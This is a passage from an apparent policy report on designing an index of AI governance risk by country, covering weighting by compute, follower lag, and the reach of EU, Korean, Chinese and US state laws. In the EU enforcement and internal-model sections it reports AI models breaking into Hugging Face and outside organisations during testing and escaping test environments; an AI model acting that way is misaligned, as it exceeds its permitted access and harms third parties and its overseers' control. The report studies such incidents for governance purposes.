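The main weakness of coverage figures is that they count a weak rule as much as a strict one. A carbon tax of one dollar a tonne can cover as many emissions as a tax of a hundred dollars. An AI index could address this by reporting coverage at several levels, for example any duty to report incidents, a duty with a fixed deadline, and a duty with a deadline and real penalties. If 73 per cent of frontier activity met the lowest standard and 1 per cent met the highest, readers could see that most of the covered activity fell short of the strictest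 standard.

A law may bind only a country's largest developers, or only those in one state or province. In that case, the index should count the frontier activity of the developers the law binds instead of the whole national share. If two laws impose the same duty on the same developer, the index should count that developer once. The index needs separate counting rules for laws that bind developers based abroad.

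### Sensitivity tests

A published ranking should come with tests of how easily it could change, and for a combined index the most important test is to change the formula. If a formula multiplies a power of the gap by a power of the share, the order of the countries depends only on the ratio between the two exponents. That ratio is 1 for plain multiplication and 9 for the cube formula. In the four-country example, C overtakes B when the ratio passes 8, and overtakes A when it passes 9.1. C therefore comes third, second or first depending on the ratio, and there is no evidence for what the ratio should be. An index that used the cube formula should at least publish the ratios at which its leading countries change places.

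Another test is to change the measure of frontier share. Becker and Saisana recalculated the Financial Secrecy Index in 32 ways, using eight measures of scale, two ways of normalising the indicators, and two ways of averaging them. They reported the range containing the middle 80 per cent of each country's ranks. Switzerland ranked first with a range of 1 to 6, so it was near the top in most of the recalculations. The Cayman Islands ranked third with a range of 1 to 37. The United Kingdom ranked 23rd, but its range was 55 to 106, so its published rank depended heavily on one choice of data.

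The choice of scale measure made the biggest difference, even though all eight measures were strongly correlated. Some were poor substitutes, such as trade in goods, which has little to do with financial secrecy, and leaving them out would narrow the ranges. An AI index should therefore test only measures that someone could seriously defend, such as chips by location, chips by owner and computing power by the developer's home country. The ranges would probably still be wide, because China's share varies from zero to just over half on the available measures.

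The governance scores also contain judgements, so index builders should vary them too. They could move each score up and down by the typical disagreement between two experts, change the indicator weights, and replace the ordinary average with one in which strengths don't make up for weaknesses. If shares and scores are simply multiplied, errors in A's score affect the result most, so that score needs the most checking.

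Readers need to know whether a change in a country's figure from one year to the next came from a new law, a new data centre or a new data source. The index can separate these causes by recalculating the new figure with last year's shares, then with last year's governance scores. If the data source or the questionnaire has changed, it should recalculate earlier years as well. NTI rescores past years with the current questions in every edition, so that a new question doesn't look like a change in a country's security. A table of these recalculated figures would have shown how much of the Cayman Islands' fall from first place came from better data.

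### When two columns beat one number

Becker and Saisana's advice to keep the components separate suits AI even better than finance. The Financial Secrecy Index has dozens of countries with substantial financial sectors, so readers may need help finding the important ones. In AI, two countries hold 82 per cent of the chips by location. A table with separate columns for governance gap and frontier share makes it obvious where the risk is concentrated, because readers can see without a formula that country A has 72 per cent of the activity and a gap of 50.

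Separate columns for share and governance score also help readers who need each figure on its own, as a company deciding where to build a data centre might. And if a country's share could be 1 or 26 per cent depending on the counting method, printing both values in the share column is more honest than hiding the uncertainty in a combined rank.

Some questions require a single number, such as whether a foundation with a fixed budget for improving AI laws should fund a small improvement in a large host or a big improvement in a small one. Under plain multiplication, a 10-point reform in A lowers the total 72 times as much as a 10-point reform in C. Under the cube formula, it lowers the total only 1.5 times as much, so C would look like the better investment if reform there cost less than two-thirds of what it costs in A. Plain multiplication is the better default for this purpose, because its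 assumptions are easy to state and its results can be added together. The foundation can adjust the result if it has evidence that small hosts are more dangerous than their share suggests.

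## Does catastrophic risk rise in proportion to compute?

Simply multiplying a country's risk score by its compute assumes that, under the same rules, a country with twice as many AI chips is twice as dangerous. Whether that is true depends on how the dangers in different countries combine and how closely computing power corresponds to what models can do.

### Sum, weakest link and best shot

Economists met the first problem when they studied public goods, which are benefits that a whole community shares. They traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of the members' contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides. If three landowners each build a stretch of sea wall around an island, and the walls are 3, 3 and 1 metres high,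 a 2-metre wave floods everyone, and raising either of the higher walls would not help. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. If three laboratories look for a cure for a disease, patients need only the best result.

The economist Scott Barrett applied these distinctions to global problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Climate change depends on the sum of every country's emissions. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest link, because the virus could have spread again from the last country where it circulated. Deflecting an asteroid would take only one country with a good enough spacecraft.

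AI risk involves all three rules. The risk of accidents during training and testing comes closest to a sum. Suppose every large experiment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in catastrophe. A country that runs 100 of them has a 0.995 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe, almost 100 times the chance for one experiment. Because the combined risk from small, independent chances is close to their sum, the common objection that one catastrophe anywhere would be enough doesn't by itself rule out proportional weights.

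Deliberate misuse is closer to a weakest-link problem. Suppose developers in five countries each have a model that could help someone make a pathogen. In four of the countries, safeguards stop 90 per cent of attempts. In the fifth, which has 1 per cent of the computing power, they stop 20 per cent. The average weighted by computing power is 89.3 per cent, but a determined person would use the fifth model, so the real level of protection is 20 per cent, despite that country's small share.

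Safety research is more like the search for a cure, because if one developer found a reliable way to control very capable models and published it, everyone could use it. The arrival of a new danger also depends on the most capable developer, however far behind the others are. The largest hosts therefore matter most for whether a dangerous ability appears, but containing it afterwards depends most on the laxest host.

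Hirshleifer found that people tend to contribute too little to public goods, though the shortfall is smaller under the weakest-link rule and larger under the best-shot rule. A landowner who builds the lowest flood wall floods their own house as well as their neighbours', whereas a laboratory can wait for another one to find a cure. The smaller shortfall would apply to safeguards against misuse if every host state wanted them equally and could afford them, but a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated has little reason to match the others.

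### The more developers, the likelier a mistake

A catastrophe could also start with a decision that someone wrongly thought was safe, such as publishing the weights of a model that can help design pathogens. Any developer with such a model can publish it without the others' agreement. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why this is a problem even if every developer wants only what is best for the world. Each developer judges the benefits and harms with some error. If publication would do more harm than good, most will hold back, but the harm still occurs if one developer is too optimistic and publishes.

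If each of N developers has a chance p of making this mistake, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^N

In one example, Bostrom and colleagues assume the true value of the step is −1 and errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer then has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly going ahead. The chance that at least one developer does so is about 50 per cent with four developers, 58 per cent with five and 97 per cent with twenty.

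The risk in this example depends on how many developers can decide independently, and their chips are irrelevant once they have the model. The risk rises less than proportionally with the number of developers, since five are only 3.6 times as likely as one to cause the harm. If each had a 1 per cent chance of error, five would be almost five times as likely as one to cause it.

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each party be more cautious when others could act too. In a version of their model where the action's true value is as likely to be positive as negative, a party should act only if its own estimate of that value is above 0.54 when there are two parties, and above 1 when there are four. A law requiring outside approval before a developer publishes model weights would have a similar effect, so it deserves credit in a governance score.

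The formula probably exaggerates the danger by treating developers' errors as independent. Frontier developers hire each other's staff and read the same research, so ten of them may behave more like three or four independent ones. On the other hand, the model assumes that everyone has good intentions, and competition could make real developers more willing to take risks.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, argues that history does not show that unilateral action is harmful on the whole, and quotes a passage in which Bostrom and colleagues concede the point. Independent action can be valuable, since a good idea also needs only one supporter to go ahead. But a record of mostly beneficial leaks and inventions offers little reassurance about an irreversible step that could kill millions of people.

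### How well compute tracks capability

These arguments concern how risks combine. Another, more practical problem is that computing power has become a worse guide to how capable a model is.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and Anthropic's Sam McCandlish both disclose that most of the company's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that this figure includes the reinforcement learning after initial training, and that many of the models used considerably less. Outsiders had generally overestimated the amount of compute. IT之家 reports that McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and thinks progress could speed up as AI takes over more of the research. McCandlish also said that the 10^26 threshold alone had left an incident involving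 Hugging Face, presumably the break-in by OpenAI's models, outside regulation.

"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov points out in a comment on backslashN's post that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 operations. The disclosure therefore shows that a developer can get very close to the frontier, and sometimes advance it, with less compute than that. It does not show that the most dangerous models take little compute to train.

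Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly algorithms reduce the computing power that a given level of capability requires. They first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. The method allows for the difficulty of each benchmark, so it can compare models that never took the same test. They then fitted the equation

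capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra computing power helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained by the same method gave an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Since exp(0.297 / 0.168) is about 6, the computing power needed for a given capability fell about sixfold each year.

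The table applies that rate to a model that takes 10^26 operations today. The last column assumes the idealised chip from the first section, which performs 10^15 operations a second and shares the work perfectly with other chips.

| Time from now | Operations needed for the same capability | Chips needed to finish in four months |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | 10,000 |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1,700 |
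| 2 years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 280 |
| 3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 | 46 |

If this is right, a country with a few hundred chips could train today's frontier model in two years. But the estimate is very uncertain. It rests on only three families of models, and Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to a fiftyfold reduction each year. They also assume that algorithms improve equally fast for large and small training runs, which they could not test. And a small developer would have to learn the new methods, which frontier developers increasingly keep secret.

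The equation also matters for country weights because capability rises with the logarithm of computing power, so each tenfold increase adds the same amount of capability. At the average value of k and the recent pace of progress, a developer with ten times a rival's computing power and equally good algorithms gets a model about eight months ahead of the rival's. The three families' individual values of k give a range of six to ten months. That lead is useful, but it would be odd to call the better model ten times as dangerous.

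### How far behind are the followers?

Estimates of how far Chinese and openly released models trail the frontier mostly fall between three and seven months. The usual method is to find the date when a leading model first reached a given model's score. Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, a continuously updated version of the scale that Ho and colleagues developed. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a similar index from the firm Artificial Analysis. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimate the gap in hacking ability.

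| Models that trail | Ability | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, average since 2023 | General | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Best open models, average since January 2026 | General | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, best open model in December 2026 (Chinese) | General | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, best American open model in December 2026 | General | 177 days | Raschka |
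| Best open model in mid-2026 (Chinese) | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Best open model in autumn 2026 (Chinese) | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

All of these lags compare models that people outside the developer could test. A developer may have reached the same score privately months earlier, so the true gap between the best models in existence is probably wider. The lag also depends on how it is calculated. Open models trailed by an average of 8 points in Epoch AI's data for 2026. Epoch AI measured a frontier trend of 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points is a lag of about seven months instead of four.

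Stanford HAI found that the performance gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed" (quoted in Business Today, 2026). It reported that the top American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026 and that the lead had changed several times since early 2025. By Epoch AI's measure, however, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a small difference in score can still represent several months of progress. Neither fits country weights of 72 and 10 per cent if the weights are meant to describe how capable each country's models are.

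The lag is about what Ho and colleagues' equation would predict. The United States has roughly seven times as many AI chips as China. If the largest training runs in the two countries differed by the same factor, and their algorithms were equally good, Chinese models would be about seven months behind. The match is partly luck, since neither country puts all its chips into one training run, but the calculation shows how a very large advantage in chips can produce a modest lead in time.

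Some developers catch up with the leaders using far less computing power. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations to train and scored 147 on Epoch AI's index. Six months later, Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 148 with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about 86 times fewer. Grok 4 was unusually inefficient, though. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that it wasn't markedly better than smaller rivals, possibly because it lacked their algorithmic improvements.

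OpenAI's GPT-5 is a fairer comparison. It scored 150 in August 2025 with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 operations, and Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of it about half a year later with about one-eleventh of the compute. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, half a year would explain only a factor of 2.4. However, Epoch AI labels its compute estimates for both American models "speculative", and the error ranges of the scores overlap. A developer that is behind can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, and so benefit from compute that isn't counted in its own total.

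### Why compute still matters

New dangers still tend to appear first where developers have the most computing power. In April 2026, two closed American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. CAISI, AISI's counterpart in the American government, judged that GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai was probably the best open model for hacking at its release, but it was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

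The order in which countries gain a new AI ability matters because the lag gives defenders time. Software companies can use the leading model to find and fix security holes before attackers everywhere have one as good. The first country to host the ability therefore faces a danger that nobody has prepared for, while a country that gets it six months later may have better defences. This is a good reason to give the leader more weight, at least for hacking. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, because governments can't develop and distribute vaccines against unknown pathogens as quickly as companies can update software.

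Computing power is also still one of a frontier developer's main needs. Developers find efficient training methods by running experiments, which require chips. Transformer quotes Anthropic's Sholto Douglas as saying that developers want to be sure they have the right algorithm before they commit to a long and expensive training run. A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations may therefore depend on far more computing power than its own training run used. So Anthropic's disclosure is a strong reason not to measure frontier share by the compute of individual models, but a much weaker reason not to measure it by a country's total stock of chips. Chips also limit how many copies of a model can run at once, which matters if the danger comes from large numbers of AI agents.

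A country can't be the weakest link until somebody there has a dangerous model. Weakest-link reasoning therefore applies only to countries above some level of capability, which few have reached today.

Few criminal groups could train a model like Anthropic's Fable 5, but a small, rich state could. Nesov guesses that training it took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods could cut this to a third, which would still take 10,000 of the idealised chips about four months. In the Gulf, G42 and HUMAIN each have permission to buy more than three times that many chips, and faster ones.

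### Capability or spending instead of compute

An index could avoid the weaknesses of compute by weighting countries according to how capable their models are, but capability scores have no natural zero. In April 2026 the best American model scored 159 on Epoch AI's index and the best Chinese model scored 152. Weights proportional to these scores would give the United States 51 per cent and China 49. But Ho and colleagues point out that their statistical model fits the data equally well if one adds the same number to every score or stretches the whole scale. Subtracting 140 from both scores would change the split to 61 and 39 per cent, even though the AI models were the same.

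One way around this is to convert the scores into a measure with a true zero. Ho and colleagues found that their scale closely follows the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. On their conversion, a model seven months behind the frontier can complete tasks about a third as long as the leader's, which would give weights of 77 and 23 per cent. Nobody has shown that danger is proportional to task length either, but the ratio between two task lengths is at least meaningful.

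Benchmarks also miss unreleased models, which may be the most dangerous ones. Developers could fill that gap by publishing their own measurements. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that each developer adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later stages of training. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's figures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems.

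Research spending is another possible measure. It would cover chips, staff and data together, and a developer would not seem less important for finding a more efficient algorithm. But few developers publish what they spend on frontier research, and the available totals are much broader. For instance, Caixin Global (2026) reports $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States, which includes companies that have never trained a large model.

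Revenue roughly indicates what developers can afford. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Weights based on revenue would therefore be at least as lopsided as weights based on chips, although a company like Alibaba can pay for AI research out of its other businesses. Salaries and electricity prices also differ between countries, so a dollar buys more research in some than in others.

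Spending on staff may soon be less informative, because if AI does most of the research, the number of researchers a company can hire matters less and the number of chips matters more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides up its computing power. The computing figures would be especially useful for an index because they would separate frontier research from the rest of a country's AI activity.

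### A threshold, flatter weights and frequent revision

Capability is more useful for deciding whether to count a country than for deciding how much weight to give it. An index could include every country with a developer whose best model is no more than a year behind the frontier, which at the current trend means within 14 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Other countries would get a weight of zero for the risks that come from developing frontier AI. China would qualify, since its models have usually been about seven months behind.

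Countries near the cut-off will be hard to place. In May 2025 the French developer Mistral released a model that scored 135 on Epoch AI's index, 12 points behind the leader. The cut-off would have been about 133, so France would have narrowly qualified, but the score's error range of 125 to 136 extended below the cut-off. By April 2026 the cut-off would have risen to 145. A country could keep its place until it misses the cut-off twice in a row, so that one noisy score does not remove it.

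Above the threshold, weights should rise with compute, but less than proportionally. The risk of accidents justifies nearly proportional weights, but the risks of misuse and reckless decisions depend more on the number of developers. One option is to raise each country's share of compute to a power below 1, as the Financial Secrecy Index does with its cube root. Another is to average a country's share of compute with its share of frontier developers. The table compares these options for countries A, B and C from the previous section, assuming they have five, four and one frontier developers, respectively. It leaves out country D, which has none.

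| Weighting rule | A (72% of activity) | B (10%) | C (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to compute | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| Square root of compute | 67% | 25% | 8% |
| Cube root of compute | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| Half compute, half number of developers | 68% | 26% | 6% |
| Equal weights | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The square root and the half-and-half rule give similar weights here, but the half-and-half rule has two advantages. Each half corresponds to a kind of risk, so a critic can argue about how much each kind matters. The rule also doesn't depend on borders. If A split into two equal countries, their combined weight relative to B and C would be 41 per cent higher than A's under the square root, but the same as A's under the half-and-half rule. With the governance gaps from the previous section, the half-and-half rule raises C's share of the total risk contribution from 2 to 8 per cent and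 lowers A's from 84 to 63 per cent.

No evidence shows that compute and developer presence should have equal weight. An index should also publish results with compute weighted at 25% and at 75%, and treat a country's rank as uncertain if it changes with the weighting. The developer count is another weakness because it depends on where the capability threshold is set, although the threshold is the same for every company.

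The index should check at least twice a year which countries are above the threshold. If followers trail by three to seven months, a country could acquire a model as capable as today's best, and the rest of the world could move on to the next one, before an annual index counted it. Shares of computing power change more slowly, so updating them yearly is probably enough, with an extra update whenever a country opens a very large data centre.

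## How should laws that bind foreign developers be scored?

A country's frontier share covers activity on its territory or by its companies, but its laws can also bind foreign developers. Few frontier models come from the European Union, yet OpenAI, Google and Anthropic must all follow EU rules to serve European customers. An index that only multiplies governance gaps by frontier shares would leave out most of the effect of those rules.

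Suppose the EU hosts 3 per cent of the world's frontier activity and passes a law that raises its governance score by 20 points. The weighted world figure improves by 0.6 points. If the law also removed a tenth of the risk from American developers, the index would still record only 0.6 points, although the true improvement would be 4.3 points larger. This calculation uses the American share of 72 per cent and governance gap of 60 from the example of 40 countries.

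Legal reach is the extent to which a state's law binds developers based elsewhere. It is separate from the leverage some states gain by supplying chips or chipmaking machines.

### Whom the EU AI Act binds

Under *Article 2* of the EU AI Act, the rules on general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, apply to any company that places one on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a model can be placed on the market through downloads, cloud services or an API, which lets other software use the model. The rules therefore apply to a Chinese company that publishes model weights for Europeans to download, as they do to an American company that sells subscriptions there. The Act does not cover AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

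The EU AI Act requires a developer from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative there before it offers a model. The representative keeps a copy of the model's technical documentation for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If the developer breaks the rules, the representative must resign and alert the Office. Developers of open models don't need a representative unless the model poses systemic risk. The regulator therefore has someone to contact inside the EU, but a representative may own nothing worth seizing, so a foreign developer mainly stands to lose its European business.

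The EU's AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties have little to do with catastrophe. Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, roughly the most advanced ones. SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the article that requires developers to test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, loss of control, manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among the risks. An index of catastrophic risk should score only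 the parts of the law that deal with mass harm.

The law presumes that a model is capable enough to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer can contest this presumption, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less compute. The Commission can also change the threshold, according to the text published by Prighter, a firm that represents foreign companies in the EU. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass 10^25, and that the Commission had not committed to the update that experts and EU governments wanted. The low 10^25 threshold still covers some capable models that fall below California's 10^26, though it probably doesn't cover China's Kimi K2.5.

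### What the Commission can do and what it has done

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, get access to a model for testing, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

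A large amendment to the Act, the AI Omnibus, took effect a few days earlier, on 27 July. Pearce, a lawyer at K&L Gates, notes that it delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI but kept those for general-purpose models on schedule. The one remaining delay, under the European Commission's guidelines, gives developers until August 2027 to bring into line any models they put on the market before August 2025.

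The European Commission has started enforcing the AI Act gently. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls technical dialogue with developers its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates them to 1 September and says that more than 30 companies received one. Mätzler is probably more reliable on the date because he founded Prighter, which represents some of the developers concerned.

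The EU's AI rules faced their first serious test after a summer in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the Commission was looking into both companies. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) recounts that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. One of the questions was whether developers run models in environments the models cannot escape.

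*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. So the EU has made two American developers answer questions about their security, which is more than most governments could do, but it has not yet made either of them change a model or pay a fine.

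The AI Office also depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026). The Office is also limited by its staff numbers. Agence Europe reports that 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the group Pour Demain that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. An index that scored only the text of the Act would leave out these limits on enforcement.

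### Models that stay inside the company

Both break-ins happened during tests, so the Act may not cover them. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. If that exclusion applies to everything a developer does with an unreleased model, the EU has no power over a large part of the danger, because a model can escape or cause harm before anyone outside the company has used it.

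The Commission has several possible answers. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and a test that ends inside another company's servers arguably qualifies, although the phrase was probably written with planned trials in mind. The *General FAQ* also treats some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example when a company needs the model to provide a product to its customers. On that reading, a developer that uses an unreleased model to write the code for its chatbot might be covered. Finally, the Act requires developers to notify the Commission once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which suggests that models under development are not wholly outside the Act.

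The text more plainly supports the lawyers who doubt the Commission's reach. Legislators wanted to protect research, and a company cannot easily plan around an exemption that disappears when an experiment goes wrong. But people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the break-ins could still count as a failure of risk assessment. Until a court rules, an index should score the EU's reach over internal models as a range.

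California's law clearly covers internal use, which may fall outside the EU's law altogether. Large developers must include internal use in their published safety frameworks and send the state regular summaries of any assessment of the catastrophic risks involved. California's penalties are lower than the EU's, however.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers activity abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. A foreign company with no Korean office must appoint a domestic representative if it meets a size threshold, such as a million Korean users a day. Developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations must assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life.

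On paper, this reach is about as wide as the EU's. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government announced that it would impose no fines for at least the first year. The fine would be less than a frontier developer's legal fees, though the developer might still comply because it values its Korean customers or its reputation.

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must file their algorithms with the authorities and pass a security assessment that focuses mostly on content. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the authorities can have it blocked. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their models to the mainland public, so the rules have almost no effect on them. The rules matter a good deal for Chinese developers, but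 as domestic law. Like the EU's rules, they do not cover models that a company develops without offering them to the public.

### Which law counts for the United States?

The United States has the same problem within its borders, because its most detailed rules on frontier developers come from states. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect in 2027, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

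None of this depends on where a company has its headquarters. American courts have similarly allowed laws in other industries to affect producers based elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork Californians eat.

Scoring the United States on federal law alone, as AGILE does, would give the country little credit for state rules that bind nearly all its frontier developers. Averaging the laws of the 50 states would be worse, since most of them have no frontier developer and no law on the subject. It is more sensible to score each developer, on each indicator, by the strictest American rule that applies to it. From 2028, for example, Illinois law will require a large developer to have an auditor and New York law will require it to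 report incidents within 72 hours, whatever other states require.

The federal government could still override these state laws. Stanford HAI records that the Senate removed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a spending bill in July 2025, and that President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that December. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. It can withhold some federal money or direct federal lawyers to challenge the law in court, but overriding state law, known as pre-emption, normally takes an act of Congress.

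Developers want Congress to pass a national law. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the three state laws share a common core, which Congress should adopt nationally while pre-empting state laws on the same risks. In September Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. The state laws remained in place in early December 2026. California's was in force, and New York had opened its register for developers.

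The effect of pre-emption on the American score would depend on what replaced the state laws. If Congress copied them exactly, the score should stay the same, but if it put nothing in their place, only foreign laws and the companies' own policies would be left. The wording of a federal law would matter too. For example, OpenAI's proposed duty to report incidents concerns "deployed models", so a break-in during a test of an unreleased model might fall outside it, although OpenAI separately proposes outside assessments of powerful models in internal use. An index should publish the American score with and without state laws, since Congress could pre-empt them with a single vote.

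### Do developers change what they do elsewhere?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread through markets. A company that wants European customers may find it cheaper to follow EU rules everywhere than to make two versions of a product. Bradford thought this depended partly on whether the product can be varied by market. Chemical companies often sell one formula worldwide, but a website can easily show Europeans a different page.

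Some duties on frontier AI developers have effects worldwide, while others mainly affect users in the country that imposes them. A developer trains a model once, so if it tests the model for dangerous biological knowledge to comply with EU law, it is testing the same model that Americans use. If the test leads the developer to remove that knowledge, everyone benefits. But a developer can easily filter a chatbot's answers in one country and not in another. Legal reach should therefore be scored higher for duties that affect training and security than for duties that affect how a product behaves for its users.

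Some evidence suggests that developers adapt. Most of the relevant developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how to meet the Act's requirements, and OpenAI cites American companies' signatures as an example of international coordination. But Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, before any of these laws existed, so the laws cannot fully explain what the companies now do. Nobody seems to have compared developers' safety practices before and after the rules took effect in a way that could separate the rules' effect from what developers would have done anyway.

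In an older privacy case, Italy's data protection authority quickly got OpenAI to make changes. The authority acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, and OpenAI blocked the service in Italy for about four weeks while it added an age check and clearer privacy notices. Shortly before the service returned, OpenAI also gave users everywhere the option to turn off their chat history. The timing suggests Italian pressure had some effect worldwide, though OpenAI may have planned the change anyway.

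Developers can also respond to a law by withholding their products. Meta's licences for several of its Llama models barred companies based in the EU from using the model weights, and Meta blamed Europe's unpredictable regulation. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that Meta also refused to sign the Code of Practice. A withheld product may show that a law is strict. But the model is still available outside Europe, the EU has less power over it than before, and a stolen copy would be just as dangerous in Europe, so withholding it may do little to reduce catastrophic risk.

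A developer's home government can also resist foreign rules. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. A regulator in Brussels may hesitate to impose a large fine if it expects tariffs in return. The reach of a law therefore depends on politics as well as on its text.

### A table of laws and developers

These differences are too large to fit into one number for each country. An index can instead build a table with a row for each jurisdiction and a column for each developer, and fill each cell by multiplying two figures:

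effect on a developer = rule strength × reach

Rule strength is the percentage of a developer's risk that the law would remove if the developer followed it in all its activities. Reach, which runs from 0 to 1, is the fraction of the developer's risky activity that the law covers, multiplied by the developer's compliance rate. If a law covers three-quarters of the activity and the developer complies 80 per cent of the time, the law's reach is 0.6.

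The three developers in the table and their figures are invented. P is American and sells its models in Europe and Korea. Q is also American but keeps its best model for its own research. R is Chinese, serves users at home and publishes its model weights.

| Law and its strength | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 50 | 50 × 0.6 = 30 | 50 × 0.2 = 10 | 50 × 0.2 = 10 |
| California, 40 | 40 × 0.75 = 30 | 40 × 0.75 = 30 | 0 |
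| South Korea, 30 | 30 × 0.2 = 6 | 0 | 30 × 0.1 = 3 |
| China, 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 × 0.75 = 30 |
| Simple sum | 66 | 40 | 43 |
| Risk removed if the laws work independently | 54% | 37% | 39% |

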